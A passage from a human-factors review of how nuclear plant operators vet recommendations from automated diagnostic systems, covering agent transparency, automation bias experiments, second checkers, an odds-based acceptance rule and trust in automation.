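- The displays may have left out the information that mattered most. An operator who has to step in when the agent pauses needs to know what it was trying to do and what it will do next.

The three experiments cannot show which of these explanations is right, and more than one may be. The complaint about the pause deserves the most attention from designers because it came from the operators and concerns the moment when they had to act. If the trouble was unfamiliarity, longer training should restore the benefit. If it was overload, training would help less, and designers would have to cut down the displays or show the agent's activity in the plant diagrams.

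A system that recommends actions falls somewhere between an interlock and this agent. It leaves the action to the crew, but its reasoning may draw on dozens of readings and cover several future steps. So although explanations worked at the component level, they may not work as well for such a system.

### The agent transparency model

Chen and colleagues developed the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model to specify what computer agents should show the military personnel who work with them. The model has three levels. At level 1, the agent shows its goal and what it is doing or proposing. Level 2 adds its reasons, and level 3 adds what it expects to happen.

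In the broken-tube example, a level 1 display would recommend isolating generator B. A level 2 display would add that the radiation on B's steam line is high. A level 3 display would also predict that the water level in B will stop rising soon after the crew closes its valves. According to the model, each display level should help people understand the situation, and so perform better and trust the agent more appropriately.

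Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the tests of SAT up to 2020 and found mixed results. Performance sometimes improved as predicted, but not consistently from one level to the next. Most workload results were weak or not significant. Trust rose convincingly in some experiments, but in another it rose only in certain blocks of trials.

The evidence on situation awareness was especially thin, even though the model is named after it. Three of the publications reported no results on situation awareness, and one experiment found no effect. Another found several of the predicted effects, which Skraaning and colleagues call small. They print effect sizes (η², the share of variance explained) of 0.6 to 0.7, which would be very large, so they probably mean 0.06 to 0.07.

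Skraaning and colleagues had other reasons besides inconsistent results for calling the model unvalidated. The displays in these experiments differed in what they showed at each level, and some showed the same kind of information at more than one level. So when two experiments produce conflicting results, it is unclear whether the model failed or the experiments tested different things. Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft noticed the same problem in a separate review. Skraaning and colleagues also wanted comparisons with a baseline group, because comparing one level with another doesn't show that the whole approach works better than an ordinary display. Almost all of the research concerned military command and control.

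These are good reasons for a nuclear plant not to adopt SAT as a design standard, but weaker reasons to think explanations don't work, since a badly specified model can still point to useful information.

### Explaining a recommendation

Much of this research does not involve vetting. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* found only six studies, about a third of its sample, in which people responded to an agent's proposals. In these, for instance, participants chose between plans for defending a base with unmanned vehicles, or accepted or rejected advice on keeping aircraft apart.

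Newer experiments on advice are more encouraging than the 2020 conclusion about SAT. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants agreed or disagreed with automated advice while running missions with uninhabited vehicles. With greater transparency, they used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported lower workload. Some also received a prompt to take their time and check the display carefully when their trust did not fit the situation, but the prompt made no difference to accuracy. This suggests that people who vet advice gain more from better information than from reminders to be careful.

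Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues likewise found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that transparency made people use automation more accurately. Letting them choose how much information to see did not improve accuracy further.

But explanations take time to read. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload, but they took longer to understand the display when it included the system's reasoning. A few extra seconds matter little when a slow leak has not yet set off an alarm, but they could matter a great deal in an alarm flood. Students in the formaldehyde plant experiment got almost no measurable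 benefit from AI advice during an alarm flood, even in its short form.

The kind of explanation also matters. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave people an imperfect decision aid in a simplified ship collision task. People followed the aid more and performed better when the instructions explained beforehand which features of the situation it used. In a second experiment, showing a confidence estimate beside each recommendation did not help.

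That is a warning for displays like Idaho's early prototype, which attached a probability to its diagnosis. An operator cannot check a percentage against an instrument, but one who knows that the software depends on the radiation monitor can look at the monitor and guess when the software is likely to be wrong. However, the result doesn't establish that Pharmer and colleagues made anyone better at rejecting bad advice, because following an aid more often improves performance whenever the aid is usually right.

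Taken with the Halden experiments, these results favor explanations that name a few readings the crew can verify and show them next to the recommendation. The system's inputs and general limits are better taught in training, because they don't change from minute to minute and nobody has time to study them during a transient. If the system changes its diagnosis, or stops because it has reached a limit, the display should show this at once, along with the reason. This advice is still partly guesswork. Skraaning and colleagues argue that nothing can replace testing each design with people in realistic conditions, and the failure to replicate the benefit in their own laboratory supports their argument.

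These experiments leave several of the most important questions open. None gave licensed crews a recommendation during an off-normal transient, with and without an explanation, and made the recommendation wrong in some runs. None compared explaining the advice with giving crews a clearer view of the plant, although a control room with limited screen space has to choose between them.

Some machine learning models are too complex for operators, or even their developers, to follow. Skraaning and colleagues suggest that operators could instead see a simplified rationale, an approach they call "translucent", but they found no established method for designing one. A simplified rationale may also leave out the factor that made the advice wrong, in which case an operator could check every reading it mentioned and find nothing wrong.

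## Checking a recommendation and catching a wrong one

To check a recommendation properly, the operator first asks what else could have produced the message, rather than starting from the readings that the software mentions. The operator then works out which readings would differ if the advice were wrong, and looks at them before deciding.

In the broken-tube example, the radiation reading on steam generator B would be high whether B is leaking or its monitor has drifted. An operator who confirms that reading has looked at evidence but has not tested the message. The operator could test it by comparing the two water levels.

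A check can fail at any of these steps. The operator may not know which readings matter, may know but not look, may look without taking in the value, or may take it in and follow the software anyway. In each case the operator misses the wrong recommendation or accepts it, so researchers need a record of what the operator looked at as well as what the operator did.

### How AutoCAMS records a check

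Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin collected such records with AutoCAMS, a microworld in which one person supervises the life-support system of a spacecraft. The system controls oxygen, cabin pressure and other conditions automatically until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor. An alarm comes on and an automated aid names the fault. The participant must choose a repair order from a menu, and a wrong order leaves the fault in place. Meanwhile, the participant must write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appears.

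AutoCAMS hides the tank levels, gas flows and trend graphs until the participant clicks on them, then shows each for ten seconds. The researchers worked out in advance which readings are needed to confirm each diagnosis. Simple faults need two readings and harder ones three or four. The hardest need two readings plus two control actions, because only the system's response to those actions can distinguish between two possible causes. The checking score is the share of these steps that the participant completes between the alarm and the first repair order, so someone who opens three of four needed readings scores 75 percent.

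This gives a cleaner record than a real control room, where many readings are always in view and only an eye tracker can show which ones an operator looked at. But each check here requires a click, while an operator at a panel might need only a glance. The score also doesn't measure whether the participant understood the reading.

### A wrong diagnosis after a run of right ones

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report two experiments with AutoCAMS. In the first, 56 engineering students trained on the system for four and a half hours and passed a test on its faults. On the second day, 14 of them worked without an aid and the other 42 used one of three aids, 14 per aid. The simplest aid gave only a diagnosis, the next also listed actions, and the most automated one also carried out those actions once the participant confirmed.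 The researchers told everyone with an aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got the nineteenth wrong. Of the 42 students who had the aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 who worked without it, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. If the aid had no effect, a gap this large would occur only about 2 percent of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The wrong diagnosis was followed by 43 percent of students with the simplest version of the aid, 50 percent with the next and 36 percent with the most automated. These differences were not statistically significant, but with 14 people in each group, only a very large difference would have been.

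These students had been careful while the aid was still right, completing 93.5 percent of the necessary checks on average. Over time they stopped opening other readings that were useful but not essential, which seems a sensible way to save effort.

Overall, the students with the aid still did slightly better than those without it. When the aid was right, they ordered the correct repair almost every time, compared with about 91 percent of the time for students without it. Over all 19 faults, that comes to roughly 18.6 correct repairs with the aid and 17.3 without. On these figures, the aid would have to be wrong about one time in five before people did equally well without it. This assumes that people would keep following 43 percent of its wrong diagnoses and that all errors are equally serious. Neither assumption is safe, since people check more after an aid has failed, and in a plant one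 wrong isolation may do far more harm than several slow repairs.

Other AutoCAMS experiments produced very different error rates. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), 17 of 23 engineering students followed a wrong diagnosis. In another 2008 experiment, 21 percent of the 24 participants did. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 88 engineering students used the most automated aid and only 11 followed the wrong diagnosis, though half of the students had already seen the aid fail once. These rates range from 12.5 to 74 percent on nearly the same task, so none should be quoted as the rate at which people accept bad advice.

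The students in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues also checked much less, opening on average 60 percent of the readings relevant to each diagnosis. During the first nine faults, when the aid was right, those who later followed the wrong diagnosis opened 49 percent, while those who later caught it opened 89 percent. A person's checking habits were therefore a good predictor of the later error in this experiment, but not in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, perhaps because nearly everyone there opened nearly everything.

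### Looking without seeing

The records show who skipped part of the check and who opened every needed reading but still followed the aid.

| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Skipped part of the check | Completed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 17 of 23 | About 80% of the 17 | About 20% of the 17 |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 with an aid | 7 | 11 |
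| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 of 88 | 6 | 5 |

Across the two later experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. The readings unambiguously contradicted the diagnosis, and the students had trained for hours to interpret them.

In the first experiment, students who caught the mistake spent much longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because the values did not fit. Students who missed it still did the check, as their training required, but spent no longer than usual on it despite the surprising values.

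In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. Five students had completed the check and still followed the aid. Four of them could not report the evidence correctly, and three of those four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it had been much lower. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could give no clear reason for following it. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall what they had checked.

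Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". Inattention seems to explain most of these cases better than faulty memory does. The students could have misremembered the readings as fitting the diagnosis they had just accepted, but a memory error after the decision would not explain the timing in the first experiment. However, the numbers are small, and the interviews cover only five people.

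The finding also limits what eye tracking can reveal about automation bias, because a record that an operator looked at the water level in A is only weak evidence of a real check.

None of these participants was a licensed operator. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots had to respond to ice forming on either the wings or the tail. The pilots made more correct decisions with accurate computer advice than with none. When the advice was wrong, they did worse than with none, mostly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Wrong advice reduced their performance more when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified where the ice was. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices.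 Expertise probably helps people know which readings matter, but that doesn't protect them if they don't take in what the readings show.

### Active and passive users

The person's share of the diagnosis may matter more than the number of readings they open. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods described a type of expert system that was then common. The computer asks for data, the user supplies them, the computer offers a solution, and the user accepts or overrides it. The user has to collect data for the machine and filter out its bad answers. Woods, who worked at Westinghouse's research center, thought that designers had given users almost no help with the filtering and that very little was known about how well people could do it.

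Woods also doubted that users could really override such a system. They are responsible for the outcome, but if they reject the computer's solution and turn out to be wrong, the consequences for them may be severe. He expected some users to accept every solution for this reason and others to find grounds for rejecting every solution, so neither group would be vetting the advice.

A passive user has particular trouble when the machine fails partway through a task. Woods quotes an account of a program that lays out the wiring of integrated circuits but leaves the last five wires for the engineer to finish. Because the engineer doesn't know why the program placed anything where it did, he has to think through the entire problem from the beginning. Idaszak and Hulin (1989) argue that operators of complex automated systems who only monitor passively have trouble moving from routine scanning to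 detecting, diagnosing and correcting a failure. They also argue that training in fixed responses to signals encourages this passivity.

The AutoCAMS results only partly support these design arguments. Students who had to find the nineteenth fault themselves nearly always succeeded, while many who only had to confirm or reject a diagnosis failed. But the second group was also shown a plausible wrong answer, so their passive role may not fully explain the failures.

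Woods suggests judging users with signal detection theory, which separates *sensitivity*, how well a person can tell a right solution from a wrong one, from the *response criterion*, how much evidence the person requires before rejecting a solution. A simple error count mixes the two. Someone who becomes suspicious of everything has changed their criterion but may be no better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Anyone trying to improve checking therefore needs to count the good recommendations people reject as well as the bad ones they catch.

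### Does a second checker help?

The best-known evidence on this question comes from simulated flight studies by Skitka and her colleagues, who started with people working alone. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, reported when they passed points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced events and told them what to do.

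The monitor failed to announce six of 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of these six on average, while those without it missed only 0.18. On six other occasions, the monitor gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students knew that the gauges and map were always accurate and that the monitor was sometimes wrong, but on average they followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them. As with AutoCAMS, the automation still improved performance overall, from about 84 to 89 percent correct.

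The students made these errors even though they underrated the monitor. They thought its instructions were right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, so exaggerated trust does not explain the errors. The tracking task needed almost constant attention, so obeying the monitor may have been the easiest way to keep up.

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. Having a second person did not detectably reduce the chance of missing events that the automation failed to announce, or of following its instructions when other information contradicted them.

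That is a surprising result if one thinks of two people as two separate filters. Suppose each of two checkers misses 20 percent of wrong recommendations, and a wrong one gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4 percent. If their misses tend to coincide, the rate is higher:

P(both miss) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here *p* is the rate at which each checker misses wrong recommendations, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. With p = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the chance that both miss a wrong recommendation is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12 percent. Out of 1,000 wrong recommendations, one checker lets through 200, two independent checkers let through 40, and two checkers with this correlation let through 120. Once the first checker has missed an error, the second has a 60 percent chance of missing it too, compared with 20 percent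 if their misses were independent.

At a correlation of 1, the second checker catches nothing the first missed. The crew result looks like that extreme, but the way crews divide their work could also explain it. If each member assumes that the other is watching the gauges, there may be only one check or none.

Checkers miss the same errors when they rely on the same evidence or influence each other. Two operators who both trust the drifting monitor on generator B will make the same mistake, however carefully each reads it. A shared mistake is also likely if the first operator says "it's B" before the second has looked. Separate sensors reduce this dependence in a reactor protection system, and the shift technical advisor's independent assessment is meant to reduce it among people. For the broken tube, a useful second checker would start from the water levels without first hearing which generator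 the software or a colleague had chosen.

Two independent checkers take more time than one, and if either can reject a recommendation, they will also reject more good ones. If each wrongly rejects 5 percent of good recommendations, together they will reject nearly 10 percent. A plant might accept that error rate for a step that is hard to undo, such as isolating a steam generator, but not for every routine suggestion.

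### Three ways to change the check

Operators could form their own diagnosis before they see the advice. Those who used DISKET searched more narrowly for a cause, and a diagnosis made beforehand would keep the first search broad. The closest thing to a test of this is the unaided AutoCAMS group, in which 13 of 14 students identified the fault that so many others misdiagnosed. But those students never received advice, so the experiment does not show what people do when the computer contradicts a diagnosis they have already made.

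When the operator and the software disagree, the operator will often be the one who is wrong. Suppose the software is right about 95 of 100 faults and the operator, working alone, is right about 91, and that their errors are independent. In about nine cases the software will be right and the operator wrong, and in about five it will be the other way around. When they disagree, the operator should therefore go back to the readings that would settle the question rather than assume that either one is right.

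This option takes the most time, since the operator has to do the work that the software was supposed to save. Woods also objects that it makes the person duplicate the machine when a different kind of contribution might be more valuable. Idaho's software detected a small leak 26 minutes before the ordinary alarms would have, which left plenty of time for an independent diagnosis, but a fast transient may leave none. A quicker version would have operators write down, before they see the advice, only what they expect the key readings to show, but none of these experiments tried that.

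A second option is to require reviewers to check certain readings before the software will accept a confirmation. This addresses incomplete checks, and the AutoCAMS results give an upper limit on how much it could help. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 13 of the 29 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had left the check incomplete, so the requirement could have prevented at most those 13 errors. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, where people checked less to begin with, it might have prevented up to 80 percent of the errors. Required readings therefore help most where reviewers are skipping checks, which a plant can find out from its own logs.

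The extra time would be small if the list were short. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students with an aid took an average of 21 to 28 seconds from the alarm to the correct repair order, and in that time they did more than nine-tenths of the necessary checks. Longer checks were less complete, with students doing 97.6 percent of the steps for faults that needed two readings and 91.1 percent for the most complex faults. For those complex faults, the group with the most automated aid tended to open the readings but skip the control actions, which took more time.

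Requiring operators to open a reading may also lead them to look without seeing more often, because they can click through a list without reading it. Asking them to enter the value, or to state whether it fits the diagnosis, would probably work better. Three students remembered a normal nitrogen flow they had never seen, and typing in the number might have made them notice the actual value. Researchers would have to test this, and typing takes longer than clicking.

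The third option, practice on failures, has the best evidence. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, half of the 88 students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. The difference was significant in the researchers' test (p < 0.03) but only barely in an exact test (p = 0.049), and it amounts to seven people. The number of correct diagnoses in between, either 5 or 20, made no significant difference.

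Among students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen the early failure also made more of the necessary checks (97.4 percent, compared with 92.0 percent for the others), and they did not take significantly longer. Their checking stayed at this level even as their trust in the aid slowly recovered. The results on wrong diagnoses cannot show whether these students also became more likely to reject correct ones.

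The benefit may not extend to other kinds of failure. Bahner and colleagues gave half of their students training in which the aid failed to announce two of ten faults. When the aid later missed a fault in the main session, only 18 percent of these students overlooked it, compared with 80 percent of those who were only told that failures could happen. But the training made no difference to how thoroughly students checked diagnoses, or to how many followed a wrong one. In an earlier experiment they describe, practice on wrong diagnoses made students check diagnoses more thoroughly, but they monitored the system no more closely when no alarm was on. Training for an advisory system therefore needs examples of each kind of failure. If the system recommends actions, the examples should include a bad action based on a correct diagnosis.

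Verbal instruction is easier to provide but less dependable. Every AutoCAMS student with an aid was warned that it could be wrong, and many followed the aid anyway. Skitka and colleagues trained participants specifically on automation bias and the errors it causes. Those participants followed fewer wrong instructions afterward but missed just as many events that the aid didn't announce. The 2010 review concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. That is consistent with these results if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two people who had already seen the aid fail still followed it the second time.

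Practice on failures takes simulator time, and instructors have to build a convincing wrong recommendation for each exercise. No one knows how often a crew would need to repeat the practice. Manzey and colleagues measured its effect within a single session of about two hours, but a crew might work with a good advisory system for months before it gives them a wrong diagnosis.

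## Deciding how far to rely on the system

After a careful check, the operator may still have doubts but must accept the recommendation, reject it or keep looking. Suppose the software identifies steam generator B as the leaking one, and the operator has not yet compared the water levels. Whether to isolate B immediately depends on how likely the software is to be right and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

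### The acceptance rule

On average, accepting is better than rejecting when

p / (1 − p) > W / R

Here *p* is the probability that the advice is right, so the left side is the odds in its favor. *W* is the loss from following wrong advice and *R* is the loss from rejecting right advice, each measured relative to the correct decision. An operator who always accepts the advice loses *W* whenever it is wrong, an average of (1 − *p*) × *W*. One who always rejects it loses *R* whenever it is right, an average of *p* × *R*. Accepting is better when the first average is smaller than the second, which rearranges into the rule.

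For the broken tube, W is the harm from isolating a healthy generator while A keeps leaking. R is the harm from ten more minutes of leakage while the crew repeats the diagnosis. If the software has been right about 95 of 100 similar faults, the odds that it is right are 19 to 1. If a wrong isolation is 30 times as bad as the delay, those odds are too low and the operator should not accept yet. In a large break, ten minutes of leakage does much more harm, so the ratio of W to R might fall to 10, and the operator should accept at once.

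The operator can also check the water level in B. Suppose it rises in 90 percent of cases when B is leaking and in only 10 percent when B is not. A rising level multiplies the odds of a leak in B by nine, to 171 to 1, and the operator can accept the recommendation. If the level isn't rising, the odds fall to about 2 to 1, and the operator should reject it.

If the ten-minute delay counts as one unit of harm and a wrong isolation as 30, accepting without a check causes 1.5 units of harm on average, rejecting causes 0.95, and acting on the water level causes about 0.25. The check is worth making if it takes less than about seven minutes, and a glance at two water levels takes seconds. Nobody will do this arithmetic during a transient, but a plant's procedure writers could do it beforehand and decide which recommendations always need a second reading.

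### How trust changes after a fault

Operators have to estimate *p* for themselves, mostly from experience with the system. The classic experiments on how that experience affects trust used a simplified simulation of a milk pasteurization plant. The participants learned the simulation for the experiment and were not licensed crews. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) describes a rebuilt version. Raw milk flows from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output tank, cooler milk returns to the vat, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste. Participants try to pasteurize as much milk as possible, and can set the pump's flow by hand or leave it to an automatic controller.

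John Lee's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992) reports four experiments with such a plant. He and his supervisor, Neville Moray, published parts of this work in 1992 and 1994. The first experiment included both brief and continuous faults. Trust fell over several trials after a fault appeared and took time to recover. During a continuous fault, according to Lee and See, trust kept falling until people understood the fault and learned to work around it. It did not recover fully even when the automation became reliable again, possibly because people who had switched to manual control could no longer see how well the controller worked.

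Lee and See note that a first-order differential equation can describe these changes. A simple equation of this kind is

dT/dt = (L − T) / τ

where *T* is trust, *L* is the level where trust would settle if the system kept performing as it does now, and the time constant *τ* (tau) determines how quickly it gets there. After a sudden change in performance, trust covers 63 percent of the distance to its new level in one time constant and 95 percent in three. Suppose a crew's time constant is 60 hours of use. If the software becomes unreliable for one hour during a transient, the crew's trust will move less than 2 percent of the way to where it should be.

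John Lee's second experiment also examined self-confidence. People who were sure of their own control skills and had little trust in the automation tended to work by hand, while those with the opposite attitudes tended to leave the controllers on. A statistical model combining trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias for or against automation explained between 61 and 87 percent of the variation in how much people used the plant's three automatic controllers. A third experiment with different faults supported the model. But part of the fit comes from the personal biases. A time series model also uses past values to predict the next one, and people tend to stay in whichever mode they are already using. The figures therefore overstate how much a trust rating could predict by itself.

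Self-confidence affects the operator's estimate of *R* in the acceptance rule. Operators who expect to find the leak quickly on their own will think they lose little by rejecting the advice. They may be wrong. Lee and See cite an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which the automation copied people's own behavior and performed exactly as well as they did, yet people had more confidence in themselves than in the automation.

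Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) reports two experiments on a simulated process. Trust fell at any sign of incompetence in the automation, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. According to Lee and See, small faults with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than large constant ones, presumably because people can correct for a pump that always delivers too much.

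In the pasteurization experiments, distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. An advisory system often produces its warnings, diagnoses and recommended procedures in one program and shows them on one screen. Operators may well think of it as a single component, so a series of false warnings could make them reject good procedures too, though the experiments did not test this.

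Jieun Lee repeated Muir and Moray's main experiment with a larger group, 12 male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, and analyzed data from the nine who avoided crashing the plant. The pump delivered the flow they requested, 10 percent too much, or an amount that varied slightly at random. Its display was either accurate or had the same kinds of error. Random display errors lowered average trust from 83 to 75 on a 100-point scale, but errors in the pump itself had no significant overall effect.

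That is weak evidence against the original finding, because the sample was small and some participants could not work out what the faults were. The experiments differed more in how much people used the automation. The Tsukuba students left the pump on automatic 64 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent in the original experiment. Lee suggests that people have become more used to automation since the 1980s, but also that the students found manual control difficult. Either explanation is a reason not to assume that people today would rely on automation as little as Muir and Moray's participants did.

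There is less evidence about nuclear crews. Jamieson and Skraaning list an experiment on trust in automation at Halden in 1997. *Trust in automation and meta-cognitive accuracy in NPP operating crews*, a Halden analysis of simulator data that may draw on that experiment, compared operators' trust with how accurately they judged their own performance. In scenarios where operators could follow rules, the two were unrelated. In scenarios where they had to reason from their knowledge of the plant, operators with high trust overestimated their performance, those with low trust underestimated it, and those in between judged it realistically.

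The Halden researchers suggest that trust affects how people judge themselves. The reverse is also possible, since operators who think the scenario is going well have reason to rate the automation highly. Either way, the operators who trusted the system most in unfamiliar events were also the most likely to overestimate their own performance, so they had less reason to check again.

### Why rejecting comes to seem pointless

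Operators also learn from what happens when they reject advice. A reviewer might catch 60 percent of wrong recommendations but also reject 5 percent of right ones. The table shows how this reviewer would handle 1,000 recommendations from each of two systems.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | System is right 95% of the time | System is right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 1 |
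| Wrong ones the reviewer catches | 30 | 0.6 |
| Wrong ones that pass | 20 | 0.4 |
| Right ones the reviewer rejects | 47.5 | About 50 |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 39% | About 1% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases. The better system makes almost no errors for the reviewer to catch, but the number of needless rejections hardly changes.

If 1,000 recommendations from the better system arrive each year, the reviewer will reject about 50 of them and be right to do so roughly once every 20 months. The other rejections delay the work for nothing. Rejecting will soon seem pointless, and the reviewer will probably do it less. If the reviewer becomes less suspicious and rejects only 0.5 percent of right recommendations, but catches only 30 percent of wrong ones, the share of rejections that are justified rises to about 6 percent. A supervisor who looks only at that figure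 will see an improvement, but the number of wrong recommendations that pass will have risen from 0.4 to 0.7 per 1,000.

Whether rejecting a recommendation is pointless depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. When the original reviewer objects to a recommendation from the better system, the odds are still 83 to 1 that the recommendation is right. Under the acceptance rule, rejecting it makes sense only if following wrong advice would do more than 83 times as much harm as rejecting right advice. That is unlikely for a suggestion to open a different screen, but it could easily be true of a recommendation to shut off emergency cooling water.

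The few errors left in a very reliable system may also be unusually serious. Developers tend to fix the frequent errors first, and the rest are more likely to come from untested situations.

If the reviewer rechecks the readings before rejecting a recommendation, staying suspicious does little harm, because fifty extra checks a year are much less harmful than fifty needless rejections.

### When one reliability figure misleads

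In the base-rate example, all of the system's recommendations are equally reliable, but a real system may be much less reliable in some situations than in others.

Suppose a plant tests its software on 1,000 faults. The software makes 5 mistakes in 980 routine faults and 8 mistakes in 20 unusual transients. Overall, it is right 98.7 percent of the time, or odds of 76 to 1. But the odds are 195 to 1 for the routine faults and only 1.5 to 1 for the unusual transients. If following wrong advice does 30 times as much harm as rejecting right advice, a crew that knows only the overall figure will accept all of the advice, including the wrong advice in 8 of the 20 unusual transients.

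The overall figure also assumes that crews are equally likely to consult the software in every situation, but they are more likely to want advice when they don't recognize the fault. If they use the software for every unusual transient but only one in ten routine faults, it will be right about 93 percent of the times they use it.

Reliability will probably drop in unusual transients. In *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, Skraaning (2024) lists what he calls systemic automation failures, in which automation works as designed but still misleads people or causes harm. For example, faulty sensors may feed it bad data, or the plant may enter a condition outside the automation's design limits. A fault that upsets the plant can also damage the sensors the software depends on, and developers are less likely to have tested the software on a rare combination of faults.

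Lee and See use the term *temporal specificity* for how closely a person's trust follows moment-to-moment changes in what the automation can do. An operator with high temporal specificity would trust the software less as soon as the plant entered a condition that the software handles badly. Operators cannot make this adjustment from the software's past performance alone, because nearly all of that performance comes from routine faults.

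There is also no minimum reliability that guarantees people will use a system. Lee and See cite estimates of 90, 70 and 60 percent for the point where trust starts to drop sharply, and conclude that the point depends on the system and the setting.

### Helping operators judge the odds

Software could display a confidence figure with each recommendation. Recommendations rated 60 percent would need to be right about 60 percent of the time, in unusual transients as well as routine ones. This accuracy matters most in unusual transients, where it is also hardest to achieve. If the software cannot detect that a radiation monitor has drifted, it may give a wrong diagnosis a high rating. Confidence figures did not help people in the ship collision task that Pharmer and colleagues used.

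A plant could also tell operators how reliable the software is in each kind of situation. In the example above, the display might show that the software was right in 12 of 20 tests on unusual transients. Twenty tests give only a rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 78 percent. Even 78 percent means odds below 4 to 1, so if the decision requires odds of 30 to 1, the crew knows it has to check further.

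Showing that software is good enough takes more tests. To be 95 percent confident that the odds of its being right exceed 30 to 1, a plant would need about 92 tests on unusual transients without a single mistake. Engineers could run these on a simulator without a crew, but only for transients that someone has thought of. To use the results, someone also has to recognize which kind of situation the plant is in, and that can be what the crew is trying to find out. When no test matches the current readings, telling the crew so would be more useful than showing them a percentage.

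Crews can learn about a system's weak points without losing all trust in it. Lee and See cite Riley's finding that people still rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. Together with the finding that unpredictable faults damage trust more than constant ones, this favors telling operators exactly where the software tends to fail.

The third remedy is to tell operators after each event whether the recommendation was right, even if they rejected it. This is easier with an advisory system than with a pump controller, because an advisory system can still produce a diagnosis when nobody follows it. Without feedback, operators may rely on what they hear from colleagues. Lee and See describe an experiment in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but a rumor that understated how often they occurred counteracted the effect.

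Feedback can also do harm when the system is very reliable. The reviewer in the base-rate example would learn of 50 needless rejections a year and only one good catch every 20 months, which would make rejecting seem even more pointless. Sorting the feedback by situation would help, because doubts are often justified in unusual transients even if they may waste time on routine advice. Crews would still see very few unusual transients in real operation, so they would need to practice them on a simulator.

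Of these remedies, reporting reliability by situation has the strongest case, because it corrects the estimate of *p* where the overall figure is most misleading. But that case rests mainly on arithmetic, and none of the experiments described so far tested the remedy with licensed crews.

### Do trust questionnaires predict behavior?

A plant has reason to doubt that asking operators how much they trust the software will predict whether they follow bad advice. In Jieun Lee's replication, the correlation between trust and time on automatic was only 0.31, so trust accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in that time. Three participants used only automatic control and three used only manual control, so their choice of mode did not change with the faults.

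Other results are more surprising. Lee and See describe a study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a questionnaire meant to measure complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on complacency caught 53 percent of its failures, while those who scored low caught 19 percent. Dzindolet and colleagues found that people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to reject the automated aids.

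Researchers also disagree about how to measure trust. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, counts many dozens of tools for measuring it. It is unclear what a general trust rating reflects. Early in Muir and Moray's experiment, the rating depended mostly on people's faith that the pump would cope with future situations, while in the Tsukuba replication it depended on how far they could count on the pump to do its job. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, responded to this failed replication with further experiments on a reprogrammed version of the simulation.

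Still, trust ratings sometimes predict behavior well. Muir and Moray found that trust in the automation correlated highly with use of it, and that people monitored automation less when they trusted it more. *The dynamics of trust* reports two more process control experiments in which trust was related to how people assigned tasks, though the relationship was weaker for human partners than for automation. John Lee obtained his close fit by tracking each person's trust in the automatic controllers over time and also measuring self-confidence. A single question about trust in "the system" would probably predict behavior much less accurately.

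Chiou thinks the usual concept of trust suits tasks in which a person detects a signal and decides how to respond, but is too narrow for more autonomous systems in open-ended settings. Most control room vetting is of the first kind, so trust can still be a useful concept there, even if questionnaires measure it imperfectly.

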